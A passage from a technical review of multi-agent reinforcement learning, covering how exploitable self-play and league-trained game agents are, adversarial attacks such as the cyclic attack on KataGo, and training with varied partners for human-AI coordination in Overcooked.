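Ding took the highest-rated agents from each method, froze them and trained a new PPO opponent against each until the opponent stopped improving. The table gives results for agents playing on the left and right of the screen, along with the highest Elo from each method, where available.

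| Method | Exploiter's win rate, left / right | Highest Elo, left / right |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.99 / 0.99 | not reported |
| IPPO | 0.96 / 0.91 | 1,082 / 1,164 |
| Two-timescale | 0.96 / 0.90 | 1,080 / 919 |
| Fictitious self-play | 1.00 / 0.95 | 1,079 / 1,150 |
| PSRO | 0.97 / 0.88 | 1,262 / 1,517 |
| League | 0.94 / 0.94 | 1,682 / 1,503 |

The league's best left-side agent trained for about 14 times as many steps as IPPO's and was rated 600 points higher, but it was almost as easy to exploit. People also beat the agents fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as defending and kicking low at the right moment.

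There are two reasons not to generalize too far from this result. First, the agents were not especially strong, since the game's built-in opponents beat most of them, so they may have been in the wide part of the spinning top. Second, Ding tested individual agents, while the guarantees for fictitious play and PSRO apply to mixtures. A random choice among several agents might have been harder to exploit. Still, developers often release a single agent, and testing agents individually is appropriate for that case.

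League training looks better in *Learning to Contest* (Savcı, 2026), though the benefit may not come from the league. In the paper's game, six agents share a resource over 100 steps. At each step, every agent either claims the one available unit or yields. A lone claimer gets the whole unit, while several claimers waste a fraction *c* of it and split the rest. If nobody claims it, it goes to the agent with the least. Cooperative agents can share fairly by taking turns, but a selfish agent can then take everything unless the others sometimes compete for the unit.

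Savcı measures exploitation as the selfish agent's share divided by a fair share, so 1 is fair and 6 means a single selfish agent took everything. League training alternated between training the cooperative agents against all past selfish ones and training a new selfish agent to exploit them. A new exploiter trained against the finished team scored between 1.20 and 1.51, depending on *c*. When the team had trained only against a fixed opponent that always claimed, the exploiter scored between 1.90 and 2.24. In the worst cases, the exploiter took about 25% of the resource from the league-trained team and 37% from the other team, compared with a fair share of 17%.

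In two further experiments, training against one learning opponent, or against four, worked about as well as the league at the two lower values of *c*. The improvement therefore seems to come from facing an opponent that adapts, rather than from keeping a history of opponents.

Savcı also tested the league-trained team against a simple script that claims at every step. The script scored 1.28, 1.72, 2.29 and 3.93 as *c* rose from 0.3 to 0.9. At the highest value, it took about 65% of the resource, although trained exploiters had scored only about 1.20. The trained exploiters had learned that the team would compete with them for the resource, so they hardly claimed until the last quarter of the game. A weak result from a trained exploiter can therefore mean that the exploiter gave up too early.

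### What happens when the opponents are all related?

*ALPHA-KITTEN* (Ananda Kumar, 2026) tested what happens when an agent practises less against copies of itself in the card game Exploding Kittens. Two players take turns drawing from a deck that contains one exploding kitten, and a player who draws it without a card to defuse it loses. The paper compared five training recipes. Four of them first trained a network to copy several teachers, then improved it by league play. Every league kept adding frozen copies of the learner, which gradually crowded out the original fixed opponents.

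One recipe limited this by reserving at least 40% of its games for the fixed opponents. By the end of training, those opponents still made up almost 60% of its games, compared with about 30% for the two recipes with a single type of teacher and 3% for the recipe without teachers. The table shows how agents from each recipe did against four outsiders and how they ranked in a playoff among the 20 highest-rated agents.

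| Recipe | Score of two language models against it | Win rate against random player | Win rate against rule-based bot | Average playoff rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied teachers, more fixed opponents | 7.3% | 93.9% | 97.3% | 17.7 |
| Varied teachers | 14.8% | 89.7% | 95.4% | 14.0 |
| Teachers from one algorithm (GRPO) | 11.6% | 89.6% | 93.2% | 5.4 |
| Teachers from one algorithm (PPO) | 13.0% | 85.9% | 91.0% | 18.0 |
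| No teachers | 12.4% | 90.2% | 94.8% | 10.0 |

The recipe with more fixed opponents did best against all four outsiders (counting each language model separately) but came near the bottom against its peers. The first two rows give the clearest comparison because their recipes differ in only one setting. Ananda Kumar's explanation is that agents trained mostly against themselves become good at beating strong players with similar habits, while training against fixed opponents teaches agents to handle other styles.

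The evidence for this explanation is limited. Each recipe used only one random seed, and Ananda Kumar didn't test other percentages. The random player and the rule-based bot were also in the training pool, so the language models were the only new opponents. Neither language model was strong, and one won just half its games against the random player. The result therefore shows better performance against unfamiliar weak players, but it doesn't show that the agent can resist an expert looking for a flaw.

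The playoff champion beat all 19 of its peers and also won 92.2% of its games against the language models. The best agent against the language models won 92.8%, a difference too small to separate the two, so a developer doesn't necessarily have to choose between the two kinds of strength. The champion came from a recipe whose teachers and fixed opponents all used one algorithm, so variety in the pool isn't the only thing that matters.

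The experiment shows that results inside a league can be a poor guide to results outside it. Among the 20 playoff agents, rank against peers had almost no relation to rank against the language models. A single rating could mislead even within the league, because in 15% of the possible groups of three, each agent beat one of the other two and lost to the other.

If every member of a league descends from one learner, the members may share its blind spots. Fictitious play and PSRO are safe in theory because each new policy is a best response chosen from every possible strategy. In practice, each new policy is the best response that one algorithm can find from one starting point. A strategy that the algorithm never finds has zero probability in the training population, so the coverage bound gives no guarantee against it, and adding hundreds more descendants may not help. In the Street Fighter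 experiment, the league, PSRO and fictitious self-play all started from the same pretrained network, and people beat the resulting agents with low kicks.

One remedy is to add opponents that the learner would not produce. AlphaStar got them from human games. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) added hand-written weak players to a poker league, along with older copies of the agent, and gave the agent a memory of previous hands. In Leduc Hold'em, a simplified form of poker, the agent won about 1.0 big blinds (the standard betting unit) per hand from the weak players, compared with 0.5 for an agent trained in the league without them. It also did better against weak players it had not trained against. With the previous hands hidden, its winnings fell by about half, which suggests that it was adapting to each opponent.

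Murgoci and colleagues also report that the agent lost nothing against opponents playing an equilibrium strategy. This doesn't show that the agent is hard to exploit, because a rock-paper-scissors player who always chooses rock also breaks even against an equilibrium player. The more an agent adapts to apparent weaknesses, the more an opponent might gain by faking one, so the agent needs to be tested against an opponent trained to fake weaknesses.

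## Does training against many adversaries stop the next one?

So far, training against many adversaries has mostly delayed the next successful attack. The agent learns to beat the adversaries it trains against, and a new attacker often needs more training, or an opponent that spends less time on each move, before it can win. But in the board game Go, the best-measured case, researchers beat every defense they tested, mostly with variations on one trick that amateurs can easily counter.

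Unlike AlphaStar's exploiters, which learned alongside the agents they attacked, an adversarial policy trains against a frozen agent.

### Winning by falling over

In one simulated game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The runner had trained by self-play against old versions of its opponent for at least 680 million time steps. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) froze the runner and trained a new blocker against it for only 20 million steps.

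The new blocker lay on the ground in contorted positions and never stood up, and the runner fell over without any contact. This blocker won 86% of episodes, while the ordinary self-play blocker won 47%.

To find out why, the researchers hid the blocker's movements from the runner. The runner then beat the fallen blocker 99% of the time, although it did worse than before against the ordinary one. The fallen blocker had therefore been winning by affecting what the runner observed. Strange behavior alone wasn't enough to win, since a blocker that moved at random, or not at all, won less than 1% of episodes. Adding opponents with random odd behavior to the training population would probably not have helped much.

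Training the runner further against the fallen blocker cut the blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A runner trained only against this blocker forgot how to play against the ordinary one, and training against both reduced the forgetting. Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack on the retrained runners. The new blockers won at least as often as the first had, by lying down and tripping the runner.

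### One adversary or several?

An agent can often find an easy way to counter a single adversary. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du et al., 2020) gives the example of a robot that learns to walk east while an adversary controls the wind. If the wind at some point on the route always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north there, and it may fall when the wind drops. With several adversaries, if the robot leans north, one of them can gain by blowing from the south, so the robot has to learn a gait that copes with both winds.

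The method picks one adversary at random for each episode. The adversary adds its own commands to the robot's, at up to a quarter of the robot's maximum strength, and its reward is the negative of the robot's. The adversaries start from different randomly initialized networks, and nothing else pushes them to differ.

The experiments used three simulated robots: a one-legged Hopper, a two-legged Half-Cheetah and a four-legged Ant. The table gives average rewards on tests that changed the friction of individual body parts, a change the adversaries probably couldn't imitate.

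| Training | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| One adversary | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| Three adversaries | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
| Five adversaries | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |
| Domain randomization | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |

Training against three adversaries instead of one helped Hopper a lot, Half-Cheetah somewhat and Ant hardly at all. Domain randomization did best on two robots, but it had the advantage of training on the extreme friction values used in the tests. It did badly on Half-Cheetah because the policy specialised in low friction at the expense of everything else. Changing the friction range fixed this, whereas adversarial training needed no such tuning.

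Hopper's test scores peaked with three adversaries and generally declined as more were added, up to eleven, the largest number tested. The total amount of training stayed the same, so adding adversaries left less training for each one. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that this caused the decline but didn't confirm it.

They also tested agents against adversaries from other training runs. Agents that had trained with one adversary did very badly, while those that had trained with three held up. But Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, point out that this is a milder test than a real attack, because an adversary from another run has never trained against the agent it faces.

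Czempin and Gleave therefore trained new attackers against each finished agent. They also used bigger populations and gave every opponent as many training steps as the agent. In Laser Tag, where two players score by hitting each other with a beam, ordinary self-play agents trained for 25 million steps, but attackers overtook them after fewer than 15 million on average. Attackers needed more steps to overtake agents trained against populations of 20 to 80 opponents, and generally more as the population grew, though the results were noisy. In a second game, training against more than two opponents brought no significant improvement.

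With 80 opponents, this delay takes 81 times as much training in total as the agent itself receives. The opponents differed only in their random starting points, so they may represent far fewer than 80 ways to play.

It is unclear whether developers should keep old adversaries in training. In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for two simulated wind turbines while an adversary falsified the sensor readings. They compared training each controller against only the latest adversary (an arms race), training against all earlier adversaries, and simultaneous self-play.

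Under the worst attack in the comparison, the best arms-race controller produced 7.9% more power than a simple baseline, while a controller trained with random sensor noise produced 39% less. This is surprising, because training against only the latest adversary can make a controller lose earlier abilities, and some controllers in the arms race did lose the ability to handle accurate readings. Quick and colleagues warn that other random seeds would almost certainly give different results, so their experiment is weak evidence for discarding old adversaries.

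### The cyclic attack on KataGo

The humanoid robots played below human level, so they may have been vulnerable only because they weren't very good. Go is a better test because the best programs are far stronger than any person. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround territory. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

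KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program in these experiments, learned mainly by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win. A search then explores how the game might continue, and each step of that search is a "visit". More visits make the program stronger but slower. A KataGo network from late 2023 is superhuman at 64 visits per move. At 10 million visits, a move can take more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

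Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attackers against a frozen KataGo network from 2022. The attackers could query the network to predict its replies but couldn't inspect its weights. The first attacker tricked KataGo into ending games too early, which worked only when KataGo did little or no searching. The researchers blocked the trick with a fixed rule and attacked again.

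The second attacker found what they call the cyclic attack. It works in four steps, the first three of which the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes:

1. The attacker builds a small group of stones.
2. KataGo surrounds the group, so that its own stones form a ring.
3. The attacker surrounds the ring from outside.
4. The attacker captures the whole ring, which usually decides the game.

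KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 72% when it used 10 million.

Yet the attacker is a poor Go player. It beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but amateurs beat the attacker. Czarnecki and colleagues' layered model doesn't allow such a loop.

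People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, normally an overwhelming advantage. The trained attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had never played before.

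### Three defenses

A person can defend against the cyclic attack by capturing the small inner group before the attacker captures the ring around it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested whether three kinds of training could teach a program to do the same.

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions with a cyclic attack under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The developer reported in a comment on the post *Go has been un-solved* that the network's evaluations of many such positions changed dramatically within two months.

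The defended network never lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained that attacker further, using 8% of the compute that had gone into the defense, and its win rate rose to 92%. It won with a slight variant of the same attack.

Another attacker used an unrelated trick, the "gift attack". It set up positions in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then needed to recapture one but couldn't, because a rule forbade repeating an earlier board position. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits.

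The developer added positions from two of the new attacks in February 2024. By May, the gift attack no longer won any games at 512 visits, and the win rate of a cyclic attacker at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic attacker, which tended to form a larger, longer ring. It won 75% of games against the May network at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of attack and defense, starting with the 2022 network and the original attacker. In each round, they trained the defender until its results against the latest attacker stopped improving, with 18% of its games against that attacker and the rest against itself. They then froze the defender and trained the attacker against it.

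Given at least 16 visits, the final defender usually beat every attacker it had practised against. But the ninth-round attacker, which was new to the defender, still won 59% of games at 4,096 visits.

A fresh attacker, trained without access to the earlier defenders, also learned a cyclic attack of its own. It started from an early version of the original attacker that hadn't yet discovered the cyclic attack. It won 81% of games when the defender used 512 visits, with less than 5% of the defender's compute. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, so the nine rounds of training did offer some protection to a defender with time to search.

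KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas and may therefore be poor at tracking a large ring of stones. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. At its strongest settings, the program won two of three games against professionals, but a retrained cyclic attacker beat it 78% of the time.

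The defender was at a greater disadvantage in that comparison because the attacker had used more than four times as much compute as the transformer program, counting the training the attacker inherited. Still, the original attacker won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits without retraining.

| Defense | Attack | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022 network) | Original cyclic | 97% at 4,096 visits; 72% at 10 million |
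| Seeded positions (December 2023) | Gift | 91% at 512 |
| Seeded positions (December 2023) | New cyclic | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 |
| Seeded positions (May 2024) | Larger cyclic | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds | Ninth-round cyclic | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds | Fresh cyclic | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 78% at 65,536 |

The gift attack is the only one in the table that isn't cyclic. According to Tseng and colleagues, an amateur who knows how to beat one cyclic attack can almost certainly beat all the cyclic attacks.

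### Why did the defenses not carry over?

One explanation is that self-play rarely reaches the positions where the network is weak. Rings are rare in normal games, so a network gets little training on them. The gift attack also fits this explanation. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about Tseng and colleagues' work, KataGo's developer says that the rule against repetition makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions. The network's predictions in the gift positions don't change when the rule changes, which suggests it never learned that the rule could matter there.

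The developer had earlier been more than 70% confident that the vulnerability came from a combination of scarce data and the limits of convolutional networks. The transformer result counts against the part about convolutional networks. A much deeper transformer might do better, but this one misjudged a ring even on an 11-by-11 board, where rings should be easier to follow. It also became vulnerable early in training and showed no sign of becoming less so as it grew stronger.

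Scarce data can explain how the weakness arose, but not fully why nine rounds failed to remove it. By then the defender had played many games against cyclic attackers, but it lacked experience with the particular rings that the next attacker would build.

This leaves two possible causes, which are hard to separate in practice. The defender may have met too few distinct attacks, and it may have memorised the ones it met. The developer lists many ways rings can differ, including their size, whether they enclose a safe space, whether the group inside can survive, and how many empty points each group has next to it. Six such features with three options each would make 3^6 = 729 kinds of ring, while the nine rounds exposed the defender to nine attackers. The developer says any one attacker will probably find one or two weaknesses, more or less arbitrarily, and won't look for the rest.

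A person doesn't need 729 examples, because the same response works against nearly all of them. If the defender had learned that response, nine attackers would have been plenty. It therefore seems that poor generalisation is the deeper problem and that the shortage of attacks matters because of it.

Training against some cyclic attackers also helped the defender against an unfamiliar one, up to a point, so it hadn't only memorised. Tseng and colleagues tested the successive defenders against a cyclic attacker that none of them had faced, taken from the seeded-position experiment. The defenders improved against it through the fourth round and then levelled off.

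### Would a much larger population be enough?

An optimist could reply that nine attackers is a small number. Defending against any one fixed attack took little compute, so a program trained against enough attackers might have no weaknesses left. Wang and colleagues also found that retraining their attacker against a defended KataGo took more compute per percentage point of win rate than attacking an undefended one.

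The later results only partly support this. The fresh attacker needed about 500 V100 GPU-days to pass a 60% win rate against the nine-round defender at 256 visits, less than the original attacker needed to learn to exploit the undefended network. The defense helped at higher visit counts, where the fresh attacker stalled. More training might still overcome it, because the original attacker also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

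Finding attacks is the main obstacle to a larger population. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 GPU-days for the defenders. At the same average per attacker, 729 attackers would take more than 400,000 GPU-days, about ten times the total for the May 2024 network.

Attacks that take less compute to find would change this calculation. Samvelyan's MADRID method searches for varied situations in which an agent fails, without training an attacker. In principle, a developer could use these situations the way KataGo's developer used the seeded positions. Tseng and colleagues also suggest using either policy-space response oracles or a defender that keeps learning while it is under attack, but they didn't test either in Go.

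These results cover KataGo only up to May 2024, when the project began releasing larger networks, which Tseng and colleagues did not attack. They cite a separate 2024 experiment in which a hybrid of the convolutional and transformer designs was more robust on a set of cyclic positions but still vulnerable.

More recent work outside Go gives another reason to distrust a defense that has survived only a standard attack. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) describes a test of six defended agents against 432 versions of one attack method, each with different training settings. The strongest 5% of attackers against one defense overlapped little with the strongest 5% against another. So a developer who reuses the attack settings that broke an older system may conclude that a new one is safe when the attacker was just badly tuned for it.

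Adversarial training needs a further change when the other player is supposed to be a partner. An adversary that shares the agent's score can always lower it by refusing to cooperate, but this reveals nothing about the agent. In a coin-collecting game from *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), ordinary adversaries collected no coins, and every agent scored zero. Adversaries designed to avoid sabotage found real weaknesses, and agents that trained with them scored well against two attacks that also avoided sabotage.

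## Do varied partners teach an agent to work with strangers?

Agents that train with varied partners usually work better with strangers, including people, than agents that train only with copies of themselves. Partners that differ in their goals or in how they divide the work seem to help more than partners that differ only in the routes they take around the room. Nearly all the evidence comes from one cooking game, and much of it relies on simulated partners.

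### Why self-play struggles with cooperation

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an opponent's mistake can only help. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which an agent chooses a move that earns 3 points against the best reply and 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In a cooperative example, the agent chooses a move that earns 8 points if its partner also plays perfectly, but only 1 if the partner makes a mistake.

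Self-play also gives an agent no reason to leave a convention. In the game with ten levers, once two copies have settled on lever four, both score zero if one of them tries another lever, so training discourages switching. In a competitive game, an opponent would exploit such predictable behavior, but here it helps both copies score.

### The Overcooked kitchen

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* to test coordination. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup earns both of them 20 points. The five standard layouts pose different problems:

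| Layout | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The cooks easily bump into each other |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is better placed for a different job |
| Coordination Ring | The cooks share a loop and must avoid meeting head-on |
| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can make and serve a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over a counter beats carrying them around it |

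In Asymmetric Advantages, self-play agents used only one of the two pots. They stood waiting for soup from that pot while their human partner filled the other one. In Coordination Ring, they usually acted as if everyone would move in one direction, and kept colliding with their partner until the partner gave way.

Carroll and colleagues also trained an agent with a network that imitates recorded human play. In a study with 60 people, this agent did better than the self-play agents in three layouts and roughly matched the best of them in the other two. Later researchers tried to get the same benefit without recording people.

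### Different seeds and skill levels

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) introduces Fictitious Co-Play, which has two stages. The first trains 32 self-play agents from different random seeds and saves a copy of each at the start of training, when it reaches half its final score, and at the end. The second freezes these 96 copies and trains a new agent to work with all of them. Agents trained from different seeds may settle on different conventions, and the earlier copies stand in for less skilled partners.

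Strouse and colleagues tested which kind of variety mattered. The table shows the average number of soups delivered per game with each of three kinds of new partner.

| Training partners | Cloned human | Varied self-play agents | Untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds and checkpoints | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Seeds only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Seeds and different networks | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| All three | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |

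Adding checkpoints helped far more than varying the network design. It also tripled the number of partners, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of varied skill from the effect of a larger population. In a study of 114 people, the Fictitious Co-Play agent scored higher than self-play agents and an agent trained with a model that imitated human play, and participants preferred it as a partner.

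Training with different random seeds produces different conventions only by luck. *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) trained populations of four self-play agents on a task where two agents must meet at one of four landmarks. On average, a population covered 2.8 landmarks. If each agent picked a landmark at random, the expected number would be 4 × (1 − (3/4)^4), or about 2.7, so more seeds would probably cover the remaining landmarks. In Overcooked, however, nearly all the self-play agents concentrated on fetching onions and loading the pot, and more seeds don't help much when training favors the same role every time.

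### Rewarding partners for acting differently

Maximum Entropy Population-based training (MEP) gives partners a bonus for varied actions. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, average the action probabilities of all the partners in a given situation and reward the entropy of that average:

bonus = −Σ *p̄*(*a*) log *p̄*(*a*),

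where *p̄*(*a*) is the average probability of action *a*. Suppose two partners reach a fork. If both always turn left, the bonus is zero. If one always turns left and the other always turns right, the average is 50% each way and the bonus is as large as possible. But two partners that each toss a coin get exactly the same bonus. MEP can therefore produce partners that are merely erratic as well as partners with different habits. In one trained population, an agent dropped onions in random places.

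The new agent then trains more often with partners it scores badly with. With five partners and the simplest weighting, it trains with the hardest partner five times as often as with the easiest. The weighting depends on score rather than regret, so it also favors partners that are just bad at the game.

When paired with a cloned human, MEP agents beat Fictitious Co-Play agents in all five layouts, despite training with half as many partners. With real people, they had the highest average score of the methods tested, about the same as two people playing together. The advantage over Fictitious Co-Play may depend on the setup. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) later compared the two methods using larger populations in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*. Both scored about 161 points in Coordination Ring, though MEP still led in Counter Circuit. The paper's versions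 of both methods scored far above any previously published result in the layouts tested, so differences in implementation can matter more than the choice of method.

Trajectory Diversity (TrajeDi) compares whole games instead of single actions. In *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021), Lupu, Cui and colleagues reward partners for producing different sequences of states and actions, measured with a generalised form of Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions. They tested the method in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. According to their conference poster, *TrajeDi AAMAS poster* (2021), agents trained with a TrajeDi population averaged 24.09 out of 25 in cross-play. Training with an ordinary population made almost no difference, with an average of 23.66 compared with 23.65 for agents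 trained without one.

Different trajectories don't always mean different conventions, though. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) describes two pairs of cooks that divide the work identically but walk different routes. Any cook from one pair could work with any cook from the other, yet the pairs differ on a measure based on actions or trajectories. A population could therefore score well on such a measure while teaching the agent only one way to share the work.

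### Partners with their own preferences

All the partners so far try to maximise the game's score, but people may want something else. Yu and colleagues built a kitchen called Distant Tomato, where both onion soup and tomato soup earn points but the tomatoes are farther away. Every partner in their Fictitious Co-Play population learned to cook only onions. When a partner brought tomatoes, the trained agent added onions to the same pot and ruined the soup.

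Their method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), gives each training partner a secret reward:

hidden reward = Σ *w*ₖ × (number of times event *k* happens).

HSP draws the weights *w*ₖ at random for events such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup. A partner with a high weight on tomatoes will fetch them even when onions would score more. HSP trains each partner alongside an agent that pursues the normal score, then keeps the partners whose event counts differ most. Half of the final population still comes from MEP.

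With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in the pot, the HSP agent scored 278, while agents trained with the three other methods scored 16 to 23. In a study with 60 volunteers, people preferred the HSP agent when they could play however they liked. When Yu and colleagues asked them to score as high as possible, the HSP agent did about as well as the others in two simple kitchens and better in Counter Circuit. It also scored 383 in a kitchen with three pots, compared with 317 to 324 for the others, partly because the other agents tended to neglect the middle pot.

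HSP can only produce preferences over events that a developer listed, even though some hidden reward can, in theory, explain any fixed way of playing. The theory also doesn't cover a person who changes their strategy in response to the agent.

### Partners that don't fit together

Sarkar and colleagues measure differences by what happens when partners swap. If a new partner works well with an existing one, it adds little to the population. Their method, CoMeDi, adds partners one at a time and trains each to maximise

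score(new, new) − *α* · score(new, old) + *β* · mixed(new, old),

where "old" is the existing partner that the new one works best with. The first term rewards competence, and the second penalises compatibility with conventions already in the population. The weights *α* and *β* set the importance of the last two terms.

The third term is meant to prevent sabotage. Without it, a partner can learn a "handshake", such as putting a plate in an odd place. If the other cook picks up the plate, the partner treats it as a copy of itself and cooperates. If not, the partner stops helping, which lowers the cross-play score without creating a new convention. In mixed play, a game starts with a random mixture of moves from the two partners, then switches without warning to the new partner playing with itself. A partner that has already started sabotaging the game therefore lowers its own score.

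Sarkar and colleagues tested this in a game where two players on a short line try to land on the same spot. Without mixed play, the new partner ended 16% of its games with the old one by stepping off the line. A moderate value of *β* prevented this. When *β* was too high, 24% of games with the old partner were perfect, so the new convention was no longer fully distinct.

In a 2023 study, 25 people played Coordination Ring with four agents. They averaged 3.68 points with the CoMeDi agent, 2.48 with a version trained without mixed play, 2.24 with an agent trained by a method that rewards different actions, and 2.08 with a self-play agent. People averaged 3.25 with an expert human partner, so CoMeDi did slightly better than the expert, though the evidence for this is weak (*p* = 0.045).

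The researchers then checked which of CoMeDi's eight conventions people had used. Twenty of the 25 people mostly followed the first one, which came from ordinary self-play, and three of the eight matched almost nobody. Penalising compatibility can produce conventions that self-play would miss, but people may not use them. Still, nobody followed a single convention perfectly, so an agent that knew only the most popular one would have met unfamiliar behavior.

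### Language models that write the partners

Teiletche and colleagues' PopGen starts from descriptions of behavior instead of random seeds. A language model proposes many ways to play, keeps the most realistic, relevant and specific ones, and writes a program for each. A second model judges whether the program's play matches its description, and a third suggests corrections. On average, the play matched the description in about two thirds of the test games. A new agent then trains with these programs and is paired more often with the difficult ones, as in MEP.

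In October 2026, Teiletche and colleagues reported tests in four environments: the landmark task, a food-gathering game, a hunting game and Overcooked. Agents trained with PopGen had the highest average reward in all four. They were clearly ahead in gathering and hunting, but their error bars overlapped with CoMeDi's in the landmark task and Overcooked. The table shows the average reward with each scripted partner in Overcooked. Here "self-play" means an agent trained with partners from several self-play runs.

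| Scripted partner | PopGen | CoMeDi | MEP | Fictitious Co-Play | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only loads the pot | 36 | 11 | 17 | 12 | 12 |
| Loads and starts the pot | 341 | 81 | 113 | 150 | 242 |
| Fetches a dish and serves | 53 | 141 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Waits for soup, then serves | 53 | 112 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 121 | 86 | 34 | 41 | 63 |

PopGen's lead in Overcooked depends on one partner, which loads and starts the pot. If that partner were excluded, CoMeDi would lead by 88 to 47. PopGen's average reward with its worst partner was 31.2, against 0 to 11.2 for the other methods, but the standard deviation over five runs was 44.6. Since no scores are negative, a deviation that large means the best run supplied more than half of the total, so the advantage may be real but isn't reliable from one run to the next.

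The other methods also trained agents with weak partners. In the self-play runs, serving soup made up a share of the agents' task actions that rounded to 0%. Agents could earn points without serving because the environment also rewarded the earlier steps. The self-play and Fictitious Co-Play populations therefore gave an agent little practice with a partner who serves, and the results are little evidence of how well those methods work when the training partners are competent.

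A PopGen population didn't need to be large. When it had only one or two distinct behaviors, the agent failed with at least one scripted partner in every run. Adding a fourth behavior raised the average reward by 34%, and further additions helped little. Overcooked has only a few jobs to share, so four behaviors may cover most of them, but a more complicated task might need many more.

### Searching for partners the agent handles badly

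PopGen's partners stay the same throughout training, while GOAT, from *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025), continually searches for new ones. It starts with a generative model that has learned to imitate many styles of cooperative play from 100,000 games played by simulated MEP agents. Each style corresponds to a list of 16 numbers, so changing the numbers changes how the partner plays.

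GOAT then freezes the model and trains an adversary to choose the numbers. The adversary's reward is the partner's score with a copy of itself minus the partner's score with the agent. This difference is an estimate of regret.

As with mazes, an adversary that only minimised the agent's score would choose hopeless cases. In one experiment, such an adversary mostly chose partners that did badly, including one that stood still in a corner, and the resulting agent was worse. GOAT's adversary gets no reward for choosing a partner like that, because the partner scores nothing even with a copy of itself. A partner that prefers tomatoes might score 200 with a copy of itself but only 60 with the agent, so the adversary would be rewarded for the estimated regret of 140.

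Freezing the model prevents deliberate sabotage. CoMeDi's training can change a partner's behavior in any way that lowers its cross-play score, whereas GOAT's adversary can only choose among styles the model has already learned, all of which came from agents that were trying to cooperate. But this means GOAT can't find a kind of partner that the model never learned to imitate. Its way of estimating regret also leaves out specialists. A partner that only serves soup scores nothing with a copy of itself, because nobody loads the pot. The adversary therefore gains nothing by choosing it, even if the agent works with it badly.

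Forty people then played with GOAT and five other agents. In a kitchen with a choice of onions or tomatoes, GOAT scored 38% more than GAMMA, an earlier method that samples partners from a generative model at random. In Counter Circuit, its score didn't differ significantly from GAMMA's or MEP's, perhaps because all three were close to the best possible score. The paper reports one *p*-value near 10^−180, which is implausible for 40 people playing six rounds each. The test may have treated related measurements as independent, so the paper's significance results deserve some caution.

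### How well do simulated partners stand in for people?

Models cloned from human behavior are useful for roughly ranking agents, but they can make an agent look better or worse than it is. A rigid agent, for example, can look worse with a clone than with real people, who learn to work around it. Carroll and colleagues suggest this is one reason training with a clone helped less in their human study than in simulation.

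Clones can also make an agent look more flexible than it is. Carroll and colleagues had only 12 to 17 usable recorded games per layout and divided them between two clones. Yu and colleagues found that such clones reproduced only a narrow part of how people play. HSP hardly improved scores with clones but raised them more than tenfold with the script that favored tomatoes. GOAT beat both GAMMA and MEP with a clone in Counter Circuit but beat neither with people.

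Scripted partners can test a preference that a clone lacks, but the developer chooses which preferences to include and how often each one counts. PopGen's changing lead in Overcooked shows how much these choices can affect an average. Teiletche and colleagues acknowledge that their method still needs a human study.

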